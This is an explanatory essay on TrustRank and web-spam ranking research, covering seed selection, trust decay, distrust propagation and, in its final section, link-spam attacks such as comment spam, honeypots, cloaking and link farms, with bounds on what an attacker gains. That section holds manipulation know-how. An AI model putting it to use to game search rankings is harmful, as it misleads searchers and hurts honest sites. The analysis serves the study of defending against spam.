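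Page 1 is good but receives no trust because no page links to it, so it ranks below all three spam pages. Every good page without incoming links has the same problem unless the reviewer chooses it as a seed.

Spam page 5 also ranks above good page 3, by 0.128 to 0.123 before rounding. Both are one link away from a seed, but seed page 4 links only to page 5, while seed page 2 divides its trust between pages 3 and 4. Page 3 would be much further behind without the link from spam page 6, which contributes 0.046 of page 3's score and got its own trust from page 5.

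The reviewer had already rejected page 5, but TrustRank uses the accepted pages and treats a rejected page like one the reviewer has not seen, so page 5 can still collect trust and pass it on. If the program had removed page 5 before spreading trust, no trust would have reached pages 6 and 7, and page 1 would have been the only good page not ranked above the spam. A search engine would presumably have dropped page 5 from its index once its staff found it.

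Pairwise orderedness, one of the paper's measures, is the share of page pairs ranked without an error. An error occurs when a spam page scores at least as high as a good page. Seven pages make 21 pairs, and TrustRank gets four of them wrong (page 1 against each of the spam pages, and page 3 against page 5), so it scores 17/21. A ranking that ignores the links and gives 1 to the two accepted pages, 0 to the rejected page and ½ to the other four also makes four errors and scores 17/21. Following the links therefore did not improve the score on this small web. But these seven pages were drawn up to illustrate mistakes and don't show how well the method works on a real network. To find that out, Gyöngyi and colleagues turned to AltaVista.

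### Choosing the 178 seeds

Gyöngyi and colleagues grouped the several billion pages in AltaVista's August 2003 index into 31,003,946 sites, roughly one for each host name, to reduce computation. They recorded a link from one site to another if any page on the first linked to any page on the second. A single link in a message-board post therefore counted as much as a thousand links placed by the site's owners.

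The researchers ranked all the sites by inverse PageRank and kept the top 25,000. Many of the highest-ranked sites were spam. Spammers had copied the entire Open Directory (DMOZ), a large directory of websites, and inverse PageRank ranked the copies highly because they linked to an enormous number of sites. The spammers wanted either a honeypot or a better score in a different ranking method that gives credit for outgoing links, since TrustRank did not exist yet. The copies show how easily someone could manipulate the list of candidates, because anyone can add outgoing links to their own site. At this stage, only the reviewer protects against such manipulation.

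Gyöngyi and colleagues removed most of this spam by dropping every site that was not listed in one of the major web directories, which left about 7,900. They checked a sample of the dropped sites and found hardly any reputable ones. The filter removed more than two thirds of the candidates without a reviewer opening them, because it relied on judgments the directories' editors had already made. This reduced the amount of new human work, but the method still depended on much more human work than the paper's own reviewing.

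The reviewer then examined the top 1,250 of the remaining sites and accepted 178, or 14 per cent. A seed had to be free of spam and have a clearly identifiable body in control of its contents, such as a government agency, a school or university, or a company. Many of the rejected sites may therefore have been free of spam. Gyöngyi and colleagues added the second requirement because such sites were less likely to deteriorate soon after someone had checked them. A site's domain may lapse after the review, for example, and pass to a spammer.

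Checking a site properly meant reading many of its pages, and the sites it linked to, for signs of intent to deceive. The manual work took weeks. Castillo and colleagues report that the volunteers who labelled the British hosts spent an average of five minutes on each. At that speed, one person could examine 1,250 sites in 104 hours.

### The test on 1,000 sites

To test the scores, Gyöngyi and colleagues needed sites whose true status they knew. They ranked all the sites by PageRank and split the list into 20 groups, each with 5 per cent of the total PageRank. The top group had 86 sites, the next had 665, and the last had 5 million. They drew 50 sites at random from each group, for a total of 1,000.

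This sample contains far more prominent sites than a random one would. Gyöngyi and colleagues wanted this because prominent sites appear high in search results and a very small site gives a reviewer little evidence to judge it by. The share of spam in the sample is therefore not an estimate of the share on the web.

The reviewer could use 748 of the 1,000 sites. He judged 135 to be spam and 613 to be good: 563 reputable sites, 37 that belonged to internet companies and organizations, and 13 that served only as targets for banner advertisements. Most of the 252 he set aside no longer existed, were empty or were duplicate names for better-known sites. He could not evaluate another 43, mainly East Asian sites without an English translation. The last 22 hosted personal pages by so many people that no single label would fit. Approximate isolation is most doubtful for sites like these, where almost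 anyone can add a link, so leaving them out probably made the test easier.

The next step was to rank all the sites by TrustRank and divide the list into groups of the same sizes as before. The top five TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam. In the PageRank list, nearly 20 per cent of the second group was spam, and the share rose to 50 per cent in the ninth and tenth groups. These percentages are rough, since the usable sample averaged only about 37 sites per group and 20 per cent is perhaps seven sites, but the difference at the top of the two lists is large. Spam sites from the second PageRank group were an average of seven groups lower in the TrustRank list, while good sites mostly stayed where they were.

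The pairwise scores support the same conclusion but look more impressive than they are. Among the 500 sample sites with the highest PageRank, TrustRank ordered about 95 per cent of pairs without an error. However, a pair of two good sites or two spam sites can never count as an error, and such pairs make up 70 per cent of the full sample's pairs. Putting all 748 sites in random order would score about 85 per cent. The more useful comparisons are with PageRank and with an "ignorant" function that gives ½ to every site the reviewer has not examined. TrustRank did better than both for every sample size that Gyöngyi and colleagues tried.

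They also reported precision, the share of sites above a cut-off that are good, and recall, the share of all good sites that are above it. With the cut-off below the tenth TrustRank group, precision was 0.86 and recall was 0.55. Accepting every site in the sample would already have given a precision of 613/748, or 0.82.

These figures imply that the top ten groups contained roughly 337 good sites and 55 spam sites, or 55 per cent of the good sites in the sample and 41 per cent of the spam. TrustRank did very well in the top five groups, but the cut-off at ten was not much use as a filter, because a search engine that kept only those groups would lose almost half of the good sites and still let in much of the spam.

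### Seeds at the top of their own ranking

The seeds may account for part of TrustRank's success at the very top of the ranking. Each of the 178 seeds receives 0.15/178 of the total trust at every step, or about 0.00084, even if no site links to it. That is a very high score in a network of 31 million sites.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Larger is Better*, measured the effect on a crawl of 358,245 sites, most of them Chinese. With 200 seeds chosen at random, seeds filled an average of 92 of the top 100 places, compared with 15 when there were 3,200 seeds. Seeds filled fewer places because each seed's guaranteed share shrinks as the number of seeds grows.

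If AltaVista's sites behaved in the same way, the first TrustRank group, with only 86 sites, would have been mostly sites the reviewer had already accepted. The absence of spam there would then be little evidence of how well trust travels along links. It would also rest on very few observations, since only five of the 1,250 sites examined as possible seeds were in the usable sample, and a group full of seeds could therefore have contained very few sample sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues do not report how many seeds the top groups contained. The second to fifth groups contained many more sites than there were seeds, so most of their sites must have received their trust through links.

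### One reviewer, and sites that trust never reached

The first author, Zoltán Gyöngyi, was the oracle throughout. He examined the candidates for the seed set and later judged the test sample. Gyöngyi and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results. They had found it next to impossible to get an expert from a search company who had the time, so Gyöngyi watched such experts at work and tried to apply their methods. No second person checked his judgments. If he had an unusual idea of what counts as spam, it would have influenced both the choice of seeds and the evaluation of the ranking, and so could have made TrustRank look better than it was. The organizers of the British collection were more careful. At least two people assessed each host, and a third did so when they disagreed, although the organizers accepted hosts in domains such as .ac.uk and .gov.uk as normal without assessing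 them.

TrustRank also cannot tell good sites from bad ones when no other site links to them. In AltaVista's data, this was true of 13,197,046 sites, or 43 per cent. TrustRank gives each of them a score of zero unless a reviewer makes it a seed. Gyöngyi and colleagues thought this did little harm, since PageRank also gives such sites its lowest score and they seldom appear high in search results. That is a fair answer for a search engine that mainly needs to get the first page of results right, but it doesn't help the owner of an honest new site.

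Sites with incoming links can also get zero, if no path leads to them from a seed. *Topical TrustRank* ran the method on a January 2001 crawl of 65 million individual pages. It used about 194,000 pages from the Open Directory as seeds, roughly a thousand times as many as Gyöngyi had, but trust still failed to reach about 80 per cent of the pages. The proportion might have been lower for whole sites, because a site needs only one link to any of its pages.

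Gyöngyi and colleagues also concede that TrustRank cannot separate good sites from bad ones among those with low scores, because these sites have too few incoming links. A low score may mean that a site is spam, or only that no one near a seed has linked to it. A check in *Topical TrustRank* suggests that the second case is common. Of 148 pages picked at random from those that TrustRank had placed in a lower group than PageRank had, only 30 were spam. In a separate check of 500 pages from all levels of a ranking, only 16 were spam, so demotion by TrustRank was still a useful hint about where to look for spam.

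Castillo and colleagues divided each British host's TrustRank score by its PageRank score, reasoning that a page with a high PageRank but little connection to trusted pages is probably spam. The ratio separated spam hosts from normal ones very effectively, but on its own it produced about 25 per cent false positives (normal hosts marked as spam). They therefore used it as one of many clues in a larger program that also looked at the text of the pages. This fits the use that Gyöngyi and colleagues first proposed, in which an expert uses the scores to choose what to inspect and then decides whether it is spam.

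### Fewer seeds or more

Other researchers soon questioned choosing a few seeds with great care. Jeh and Widom's result on mixing landing pages implies that TrustRank's scores are the average of the scores from starting at each seed alone, so a subject with many seeds has more influence on the ranking than a subject with few. *Topical TrustRank* traced the scores of the top 50 pages in the 2001 crawl back to their seeds and found that Reference, Regional and Games, the subjects with the most seeds, dominated. A spammer who gets a link from a page in one of these subjects may outrank honest pages in a subject with few seeds. With only 178 seeds, all run by institutions, many subjects must have had none.

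Directories offer many more seeds without extra reviewing. *Topical TrustRank* used data from a Swiss search engine with about 350,000 sites, and took 20,005 sites from the engine's own directory as seeds. Of the 3,589 spam sites on a list the company supplied, PageRank put 90 in its top ten groups and TrustRank put 58. This reduction of about a third is much less striking than the result on AltaVista's data.

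The two tests differ in too many ways to tell why their results differed. The Swiss seeds had not passed a strict review, and 95 of the sites in the directory were on the company's own spam list. The researchers had also treated a whole site as a seed if the directory listed even one of its pages.

Jiang and colleagues used all the .gov and .edu sites in their Chinese crawl as seeds, instead of picking sites by hand or from a directory. They compared the result with that from a small set chosen roughly as Gyöngyi had chosen his, then labelled a sample of 1,000 sites by hand. Good sites fared about the same with either set, but the large set demoted spam further, always by more than 5.8 groups on average. The report is two pages long and covers a single crawl, so it does not settle whether large seed sets are better in general. The choice of domains resembles Gyöngyi's rule that a seed must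 have an identifiable organization behind it, though Jiang and colleagues judged sites by their domain instead of reading them.

A larger seed set can also tolerate more mistakes, as in EigenTrust. One corrupt seed among Gyöngyi's 178 would receive 0.56 per cent of the trust that the program hands out at each restart. That is more than the 0.47 per cent that all 95 Swiss spam sites would receive together if they were among the 20,005 seeds.

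## How trust falls with distance from the seeds (2004–2006)

TrustRank applies one formula about twenty times. The final scores do not show how much of a page's trust came from a nearby seed and how much from a distant one, but rewriting the formula as a sum separates the two.

### Trust after each link

The formula is t = αTt + (1 − α)d. Since t appears on both sides, we can replace the t on the right with the whole right-hand side:

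t = (1 − α)d + (1 − α)αTd + α²T²t

Doing the same to the last term, over and over, gives

t = (1 − α)(d + αTd + α²T²d + α³T³d + …)

or, for short, t = (1 − α) Σ αᵏTᵏd, with k running from 0 upwards. The term left over at the end shrinks towards zero because α is less than 1.

Tᵏd gives the probability that a surfer who starts at a random seed and follows k links will be on each page. The kth term of the sum, counting from zero, is the trust that arrives after exactly k links. If every page has at least one outgoing link, no trust is lost, and the total for step k is (1 − α)αᵏ. With α = 0.85, that is 15 per cent at step 0 (the seeds' own share), 12.75 per cent after one link and 10.8 per cent after two. Steps 0 to 4 together account for 56 per cent of the trust, and steps 0 to 10 for 83 per cent.

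This also explains why twenty rounds were enough for Gyöngyi and colleagues. By then the program has computed the first twenty terms exactly, and the later terms account for only 3.9 per cent of the trust.

A single page's score falls much faster than these totals because each page divides its trust among its links. Suppose there is one seed, every page has ten links, and no two links lead to the same page. Each step from the seed then multiplies the score per page by 0.85/10, or 0.085.

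| Links from the seed | Share of all trust | Number of pages | Share of each page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 1 | 15% |
| 1 | 12.75% | 10 | 1.275% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 100 | 0.108% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 1,000 | 0.0092% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 10,000 | 0.00078% |

A page four links away has about 1/19,000 of the seed's score. On AltaVista's network, where each of the 178 seeds got 0.00084 from the restarts, a single path of this kind would give a site about 0.00000004 after four links. The average score over 31 million sites is at most about 0.00000003, so beyond four links, one path from one seed would not be enough to raise a site above the average. These figures are only a rough guide, because real sites vary widely in their number of links and many have several paths from several seeds.

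Each step in the series is one link that the surfer follows, and the surfer may take a longer route than the shortest one. In the seven-page example, good page 3 is one link from seed page 2, but only 0.032 of page 3's score of 0.123 arrives after one link. Slightly more, 0.035, arrives after three links, and two thirds of that 0.035 comes from seed page 4 through spam pages 5 and 6.

### Dampening and splitting

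TrustRank's formula reduces trust in two ways, which Gyöngyi and colleagues introduce separately and justify differently. They begin with a rule that gives full trust to every page within M links of an accepted seed. They try it on the seven-page web, this time with a reviewer who checks pages 1, 3 and 6 and accepts the first two. With M = 2, all four good pages receive trust and no spam does. With M = 3, spam page 5 also receives trust, and precision drops from 1 to 4/5. Among the trusted pages that the reviewer didn't check, the good share drops from two of two to two of three.

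Gyöngyi and colleagues propose trust dampening, which lowers a page's score the further it is from a seed, because we can be less certain of a page the further it is from anything a person has checked. A page one link from a seed gets a score of β, which is less than 1, a page two links away gets β², and so on. If a page is one link from a seed by one route and two by another, they suggest taking either the higher score or the average.

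Trust splitting divides a page's trust among the pages it links to, because Gyöngyi and colleagues think that people take less care over each link when they put many on a page. Someone who links to five pages has probably looked at all of them, while a list of hundreds is likely to include a bad one. A page's trust is the sum of the shares it receives. If one seed links to two pages and another links to three, a page they both link to gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 of a seed's trust.

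Gyöngyi and colleagues give no figures for their observation that people choose links less carefully on pages with many links, and there are obvious exceptions. An edited web directory has many links, and its editors are supposed to have looked at each one. Gyöngyi and colleagues relied on those editors to filter their candidate seeds, yet their formula passes almost no trust along each of a directory's links.

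A better reason for splitting is that it limits what an attacker can gain from one deceived page. This reason does not depend on how carefully people link. With dampening alone, every false page that a deceived seed linked to would receive β.

The two reductions can also rank pages differently. With pages 2 and 4 as the seeds of the seven-page web, dampening alone gives good page 3 and spam page 5 the same score, but splitting puts the spam page ahead. Gyöngyi and colleagues left the interaction between dampening and splitting to later research.

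Baoning Wu, Vinay Goel and Brian Davison of Lehigh University took up part of that question in a paper for a workshop in Edinburgh in May 2006. Finin, Kagal and Olmedilla summarize the paper in *Report on the Models of Trust for the Web Workshop (MTW'06)*. It describes several ways for a page to divide its trust among the pages it links to, and three ways for a page to combine the shares it receives: accumulation, maximum share and maximum parent. Accumulation, the method TrustRank uses, adds up the shares. Maximum share keeps only the largest one. Maximum parent adds them up but caps the total at the score of the most trusted page that links to the receiving page.

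Suppose 100 pages, each with a score of 0.05, pass 0.01 each to the same page. Accumulation gives that page a score of 1, which is 20 times the score of any page that links to it. Maximum share gives it 0.01, and maximum parent gives it 0.05. Adding the shares makes sense if 100 people independently decided to link to the page. If one spammer posted the link on 100 message boards, the other 99 links add no evidence, and either of the other rules would ignore most of them. But those rules would also limit the score of an honest page that many people chose to link to.

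### Why the score is not a probability

Gyöngyi and colleagues set α to 0.85 because the original PageRank report had used that value and the literature had since treated it as standard. In PageRank, α describes how often a surfer follows a link instead of jumping, which has nothing to do with spam. Dampening is meant to express growing doubt, so one might expect α to depend on how often good pages link to bad ones, but Gyöngyi and colleagues did not estimate it from that frequency.

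A short calculation shows how far a page's trust score can be from the probability that the page is good. Suppose 5 per cent of the links on good pages lead to bad pages, and bad pages link only to other bad pages. A surfer who starts at a seed and follows k links then has a 0.95ᵏ chance of being on a good page. The table compares this chance with the trust score at the same distance, taking the seed's score as 1.

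| Links from the seed | Chance that the page is good | Dampening alone | Dampening, and splitting among ten links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.0072 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.000052 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00000000002 |

A page four links from a seed still has a four in five chance of being good, although its score is a tiny fraction of the seed's. The gap would be even wider on the real web, because spam pages often link to good ones. If half of spam pages' links pointed to good pages, the surfer's chance of being on a good page would never fall below 10/11, while the score would still fall towards zero.

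Setting α to 0.95 to match the 5 per cent would not turn the score into a probability, since pages would still split their trust and add up what they received. It would also let more trust reach spam. If bad pages never link back to good ones, the share of trust that ends up on good pages is (1 − α)/(1 − 0.95α). Bad pages therefore end up with 22 per cent of the trust when α is 0.85, and 49 per cent when α is 0.95. When α is 0.5, they end up with only 5 per cent, but three quarters of the trust stays within one link of a seed.

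An estimate of how often good pages link to bad ones would help an engineer choose α, mainly by helping to balance how far trust spreads against how much of it leaks to bad pages. TrustRank's designers had no such estimate.

### Subjects with too few seeds

How far a page is from a seed also depends on where the reviewers looked for seeds. *Topical TrustRank*, by the same three researchers at Lehigh, tries to correct for subjects that have more seeds than others. It sorts the seeds into n subjects and runs TrustRank once for each subject, using only that subject's seeds. Calling the resulting scores t₁, t₂ and so on, and the numbers of seeds m₁, m₂ and so on, ordinary TrustRank is equivalent to

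t = (m₁t₁ + m₂t₂ + … + mₙtₙ)/(m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

so a subject with 1,000 seeds has 100 times the weight of one with ten. Topical TrustRank replaces this with t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ, in which all subjects count equally.

*Topical TrustRank* illustrates the difference on a web of eight pages, with one seed in one subject and two in another. Page 3 is one link from the lone seed. Page 6 is two links from the nearest seed but receives trust from both subjects. Ordinary TrustRank ranks page 6 first, with a score of 0.085 to page 3's 0.060. Adding the scores from the two subjects reverses the order, with 0.173 for page 3 and 0.152 for page 6. The paper presents this as an improvement, arguing that a page one link from a seed is less likely to be spam than a page two links away.

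In the main test, on the Swiss data, ordinary TrustRank left 58 known spam sites in its top ten groups, while Topical TrustRank left 42. To check whether the improvement came from the subjects themselves, the researchers also divided the seeds at random ten times, into sets of the same sizes as the subjects. The random divisions left between 46 and 74 spam sites, with an average of 55, so dividing by subject did better than all ten.

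The researchers then tried several refinements. Giving more weight to seeds with a high PageRank reduced the number from 42 to 37, as did dividing the 20 subjects into 326 finer ones. Combining four refinements reduced it to 33, which is 43 per cent below ordinary TrustRank. That figure probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the researchers compared all the variants on the same list of spam sites. The gain was also confined to the top of the ranking. Over all 3,589 listed spam sites, ordinary TrustRank moved a site down by an average of 1.26 groups from its place in PageRank, and Topical TrustRank by 1.29.

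The researchers sampled 164 pages from the 2001 crawl that Topical TrustRank had placed in a lower group than PageRank had, and found that 50 (30 per cent) were spam. The figure for ordinary TrustRank was 20 per cent. They then pooled the 133 spam pages found in such checks, and counted 17 in Topical TrustRank's top ten groups and 21 in TrustRank's. This comparison is biased towards Topical TrustRank, because 103 of the 133 pages came from lists of pages that some version of it had already demoted.

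None of these tests measured the effect on honest pages in subjects with few seeds, although those are the pages the bias hurts. *Topical TrustRank* deliberately focuses on spam, but it acknowledges that giving small subjects more weight also promotes the spam in them. If 20 subjects have equal weight, each seed in a subject with ten seeds gets 1/200 of the trust distributed at restarts, compared with 1/20,005 in ordinary TrustRank with 20,005 seeds. A link from that seed would therefore give a spammer about 100 times as much trust as it would in ordinary TrustRank.

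Even with seeds in every subject, trust from a seed about sport may end up on a distant page about something else, because the subject tends to drift as the surfer moves away from a seed. *Topical TrustRank* suggests having a program classify each page and pass more trust to pages on the same subject, but leaves this for later work.

### An enemy's enemy

TrustRank does not use the reviewer's rejections. Writing trust as +1 and distrust as −1 and multiplying along each path as before would include them, but two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. If Ann distrusts Bob and Bob distrusts Carol, the result would be +1, meaning that Ann should trust Carol.

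Guha, Kumar and colleagues explain in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (2004) why it is sometimes reasonable, and sometimes not, to trust people who are distrusted by someone you distrust. If Ann distrusts Bob because his values are the opposite of hers, the people he dislikes may suit her well. But if she distrusts Bob because she thinks his judgment is poor, and he thinks poorly of Carol's judgment, Ann has reason to distrust Carol even more than Bob. A single number for distrust does not record which reason Ann had.

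Multiplication can also produce absurd results. If Ann trusts Bob, Bob trusts Carol and Carol distrusts Ann, the product around the circle is −1, which implies that Ann distrusts herself. The random surfer model cannot represent distrust, because the probability of being on a page cannot be negative.

Guha and colleagues compared ways of handling distrust on data from Epinions, a site where people reviewed products and could mark other users as trusted or distrusted. Epinions paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews, which led many to try to cheat. Partly because of this, the site had added the distrust option about six months after opening. The data covered 131,829 users and 841,372 links between them, of which 85 per cent were marks of trust.

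There were no common seeds. Each user was the starting point for predictions about whom that user would trust, and the program could use more than direct chains of trust. If two users trusted the same person, for example, it could infer that each might trust the other people whom the other trusted. Guha and colleagues tried three treatments of distrust:

- ignoring it;
- one-step distrust, which passes on the distrust that trusted people express but gives no weight to the opinions of people whom the user distrusts;
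- propagated distrust, which multiplies positive and negative numbers along the whole path.

The researchers hid 3,250 links, one at a time, and had the program predict whether each was trust or distrust. They compared 81 combinations of settings. Always guessing trust would be wrong only about 15 per cent of the time, so they also counted errors on 996 of the links, split evenly between trust and distrust, where that guess would be wrong half the time.

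One-step distrust gave the best result, with errors on 6.4 per cent of all the links and 14.7 per cent of the balanced set. With the same settings but no distrust, the errors were 7.7 and 18.0 per cent. Even those runs made some use of distrust when turning a score into a yes or no. The program took the majority label among people with similar scores whom the user had already marked as trusted or distrusted. When it used a simple cut-off based on the overall proportion of trust instead, ignoring distrust produced errors on 50 per cent of the balanced set, no better than always guessing trust. One-step distrust reduced this to about 25 per cent.

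With the simple cut-off and only direct chains, propagated distrust was wrong on 36.5 per cent of all links, more than twice the error from always guessing trust, while one-step distrust was wrong on 11.9 per cent. Propagated distrust did much better in some other combinations and occasionally beat one-step distrust, but Guha and colleagues recommend the one-step version in most cases because it is robust and easy to compute.

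Their experiment also compared two decay factors. In some runs they multiplied the results of paths of length k by γᵏ, with γ set to 0.5 or 0.9, and added them up, much as TrustRank does with αᵏ. With one-step distrust, 0.5 produced fewer errors on the balanced set when the program used a cut-off, and 0.9 produced fewer when it followed the majority. Most of the pairs in the test were only two links apart, though, so the experiment is a poor guide to trust over long distances.

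Finin and colleagues list the question of how distrust spreads among the open questions from the 2006 workshop. Some years later, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues wrote in *A Novel Approach to Propagating Distrust* that it was still challenging to model this spread in a way that is both logically consistent and psychologically plausible.

### Spreading distrust backwards

Web links avoid part of this difficulty, because a link normally expresses approval and there is no standard way to mark one as disapproval. If good pages seldom link to bad ones, a page that links to known spam is probably bad itself. Distrust can therefore spread backwards, from a spam page to the pages that link to it, without negative numbers.

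Vijay Krishnan and Rashmi Raj of Stanford built Anti-Trust Rank on this idea in 2006. The method spreads distrust from a seed set of bad pages through reversed links, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues in *Propagating Both Trust and Distrust with Target Differentiation for Combating Web Spam*. It uses TrustRank's formula with the links reversed and all restarts at known spam, so a high score is a bad sign. Krishnan and Raj chose spam pages with a high PageRank as seeds because many pages lead to such a page within a few links, so distrust can reach them quickly. In their workshop paper, Wu, Goel and Davison also send trust along outgoing links and distrust along incoming ones. They argued that a page should be penalized for linking to known spam, according to *trust and the internet web search spam*, a blog post about the paper.

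Krishnan and Raj tested their method on a 2002 crawl of the .uk domain, with 18.5 million pages and about 300 million links. They could not check so many pages by hand, so they counted a page as spam if its address contained a word such as "viagra" or "casino". This marked 52,285 pages, or 0.28 per cent. They chose 40 of these as seeds for Anti-Trust Rank and 40 unmarked pages as seeds for TrustRank, and confirmed by hand that the first set was spam and the second was not. They then compared the pages with the highest Anti-Trust Rank scores with those with the lowest TrustRank scores.

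Anti-Trust Rank generally found a higher proportion of spam than TrustRank, and it improved further with 80 and 120 seeds. The spam pages it found had, on average, more than six times the PageRank of those TrustRank found, so searchers were more likely to come across them.

The comparison put TrustRank at a disadvantage, because the bottom of its ranking also holds all the good pages that trust never reaches. The test may also have favored Anti-Trust Rank. If a site has "casino" in its name, every page on it counts as spam, and those pages are likely to link to one another, so some of the spam it found may have been other pages on the same sites as its seeds.

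Spreading distrust backwards can give good pages more distrust than spam pages. Suppose the reviewer knows of only one spam page on the seven-page web, page 5, and the program applies Anti-Trust Rank with α = 0.85. Page 5 gets a distrust score of 0.17. Good page 4, which links to it, gets 0.15. Page 2, which links to page 4, also gets 0.15, and the good pages 1 and 3 get 0.07 each. Spam page 6 gets 0.03, and spam page 7 gets 0.

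All four good pages look worse than two of the three spam pages because of a single link from a good page to a spam page. Page 7 receives no distrust because it has no outgoing links, so it can't be reached by following links backwards from page 5. The example exaggerates the problem, since one bad link matters far more among seven pages than among millions. But the same thing can happen to an honest message board where a spammer has posted a link, and to the honest pages that link to that board. Spammers can also keep a page free of distrust by never linking it to spam that a reviewer might find.

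Distrust is strongest near known spam, just as trust is strongest near known good pages, and neither helps much with pages far from both. Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting practice, in which search engineers usually spread trust to move spam down the results and distrust to detect it.

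## False nodes attached near the seeds: what an attacker can gain (2002–2007)

When every restart leads to a seed, a fake page receives no trust merely by existing. A spammer needs links from honest pages, preferably seeds or pages near them, because these have more trust to pass on.

In *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina classify web pages by how much control a spammer has over them. The spammer fully controls some pages and cannot change most others. In between are pages that belong to other people but accept contributions from strangers, such as blogs with open comments. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina assume that a spammer can add one link to each of a limited number of these pages, because posting on them usually takes some work.

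### Links from honest pages

Blog comments took spammers the least work. Gilad Mishne, David Carmel and Ronny Lempel describe the method in *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (ed. Davison, 2005). The spammer wrote a simple program that visited blogs at random and posted comments linking to the spam page. Blogs linked to one another densely and changed often, so many of them ranked well and had score to pass on. The link was meant for search engines rather than readers, so the comment could say anything, such as a polite remark about the story with a mention of a trip to Las Vegas.

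Web directories were better guarded, but they were also more useful to attackers because they tended to have a high PageRank. Some let site owners submit their own links, and a careless or deceived editor could let spam through.

A honeypot is a useful page that attracts links from people but contains hidden links to a spammer's target. *Web Spam Taxonomy* gives the example of a copy of some Unix documentation, which programmers find useful and link to. The spammer can hide a link by attaching it to a transparent image one pixel wide, or by cloaking, which means sending one version of a page to search engines and another to people. People who link to the honeypot have seen only a useful page, and a reviewer who opens it in a browser may see nothing wrong either, so cloaking threatens the human check as well as the links.

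Spammers also exchanged links with one another, took over expired domains and bought links. In February 2006, Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Manually Nailing Site's PageRank* reported a forum discussion about a drop in the PageRank of sites that sold PageRank on eBay. Forum members could not tell whether Google's staff had lowered it by hand or a general update was responsible. A seller could also deceive buyers by redirecting a page to a highly ranked address, such as Google's own, which made Google's toolbar show a false PageRank for the page.

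In 2005, Google, Yahoo and MSN Search agreed with makers of blogging software on rel="nofollow", a mark in a page's code for links that the site's owner does not vouch for. Search engines that honour it pass no score along the link. If blogging software adds it to every link in a comment, comment spam gains a spammer no trust.

Mishne and colleagues thought the mark could weaken the links between blogs, which are part of what makes blogs useful, and that site owners could abuse it. Many bloggers did not intend to use it, and Yahoo's search blog had announced the mark but not yet adopted it. Other remedies, such as making people register or solve a puzzle before commenting, also discouraged honest comments and did not address the comments already on millions of pages. Mishne and colleagues proposed comparing the wording of the blog post, the comment and the linked page, since a personal blog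 and a casino site have little vocabulary in common.

The mark also works only if the owner adds it. An owner who sells a link has no reason to mark it, and one who links to a honeypot doesn't know the mark is needed.

### The most that a link can bring

Let F be the trust that honest pages send over attack links at each step, before the decay factor reduces it. An honest page with a score of 0.001 and 50 links, for example, sends 0.00002 over each. Let S be the total score of all the attacker's pages. None of them is a seed, so the restarts give them nothing. They receive αF from outside and at most αS from one another, so

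S ≤ αF + αS

and therefore S ≤ αF/(1 − α). With α = 0.85, the attacker's total is at most 5.67F. The number of pages does not appear in the formula, so ten million fake pages have the same limit as ten. The attacker reaches the limit if every page has a link and all the links stay inside the group. Linking back to the honest pages, in the hope of raising F, never raises the total, because trust that goes out comes back reduced, if it comes back at all.

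Most spammers want a high score for one target page, not a high total. Suppose all the attack links lead to the target, and the target exchanges links with one helper page. Writing t for the target's score and h for the helper's:

t = αF + αh

h = αt

Substituting the second equation into the first gives t = αF/(1 − α²), or 3.06F. The helper has no trust of its own and returns what the target sends, so each round trip brings back α², or 72 per cent. A hundred helpers would give the target no more trust than one, because the target would divide the same trust among them and get the same amount back.

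If the links lead to a honeypot instead, and the honeypot exchanges links with the target, the target gets α times as much. With α = 0.85, hiding the target behind useful content therefore lowers its score by only 15 per cent.

| Arrangement | Formula | With α = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Target without helpers | αF | 0.85F |
| Target behind a honeypot | α²F/(1 − α²) | 2.60F |
| Target with one or more helpers | αF/(1 − α²) | 3.06F |
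| All the attacker's pages together | αF/(1 − α) | 5.67F |

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, work out the corresponding formula for ordinary PageRank. With k helper pages on a web of N pages, the target's score is

t = [αF + (1 − α)(αk + 1)/N]/(1 − α²)

The first part is the same as before. The second comes from random jumps and grows with k. Each helper adds α/(1 + α) divided by N, which is 0.46/N, and nothing stops the spammer from adding more except the cost of running them. (A farm that became a large part of the web would increase N as well, so the target could never hold more than 46 per cent of all the score.)

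They also prove that the target scores highest only when every helper links only to the target, every link from outside the farm leads to the target, and the target links only to helpers. More elaborate patterns lower the score, though a spammer may accept the loss to make the farm harder to recognise.

### Next to a seed, and three links further out

AltaVista's 178 seeds each received at least 0.15/178 of the trust, or 0.000843. Suppose one seed links to 50 other sites, including an attacker's, perhaps through a post on the seed's message board. Then F is at least 0.000843/50, or 0.0000169, and the attacker's group can collect 5.67 times that, or 0.0000955. The average score over 31 million sites is at most 0.000000032, so the group can score at least as much as about 3,000 average sites combined.

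A single target with a helper would have about 1,600 times the average site's score. To get the same score in ordinary PageRank without any outside links, the spammer would need about 3,500 fake sites. Under TrustRank, fake sites are worthless without an outside link, but one such link in the right place can replace thousands of them.

The seed's other 49 links may all lead to honest sites. An honest site with one of these links scores 0.85F if it gets no trust from elsewhere and its own links never lead back to it. The attacker's target also has one link from the seed, but it scores 3.6 times as much because the trust it passes on keeps returning to it.

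The attack link could instead be three steps out, on a site that the seed reaches through two others. If every site on the way also has 50 links, each step multiplies the trust by 0.85/50, or 0.017, and three steps multiply it by about 0.000005. The attacker's group then has 0.015 of an average site's score and would need about 200,000 such links to match the single link on the seed. If the seed and the two sites in between had ten links each instead of 50, the group would have the score of 1.8 average sites. Both scores count only one path from one seed, so they are on the low side for a site that many honest sites link to.

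A program that posts comments all night might be able to place two hundred thousand links, but targeting the right sites would take far less effort. An attacker can try this without seeing the seed list, because TrustRank's published rule for choosing seeds favours sites that are run by institutions and link to many others, and anyone can look for universities with open message boards.

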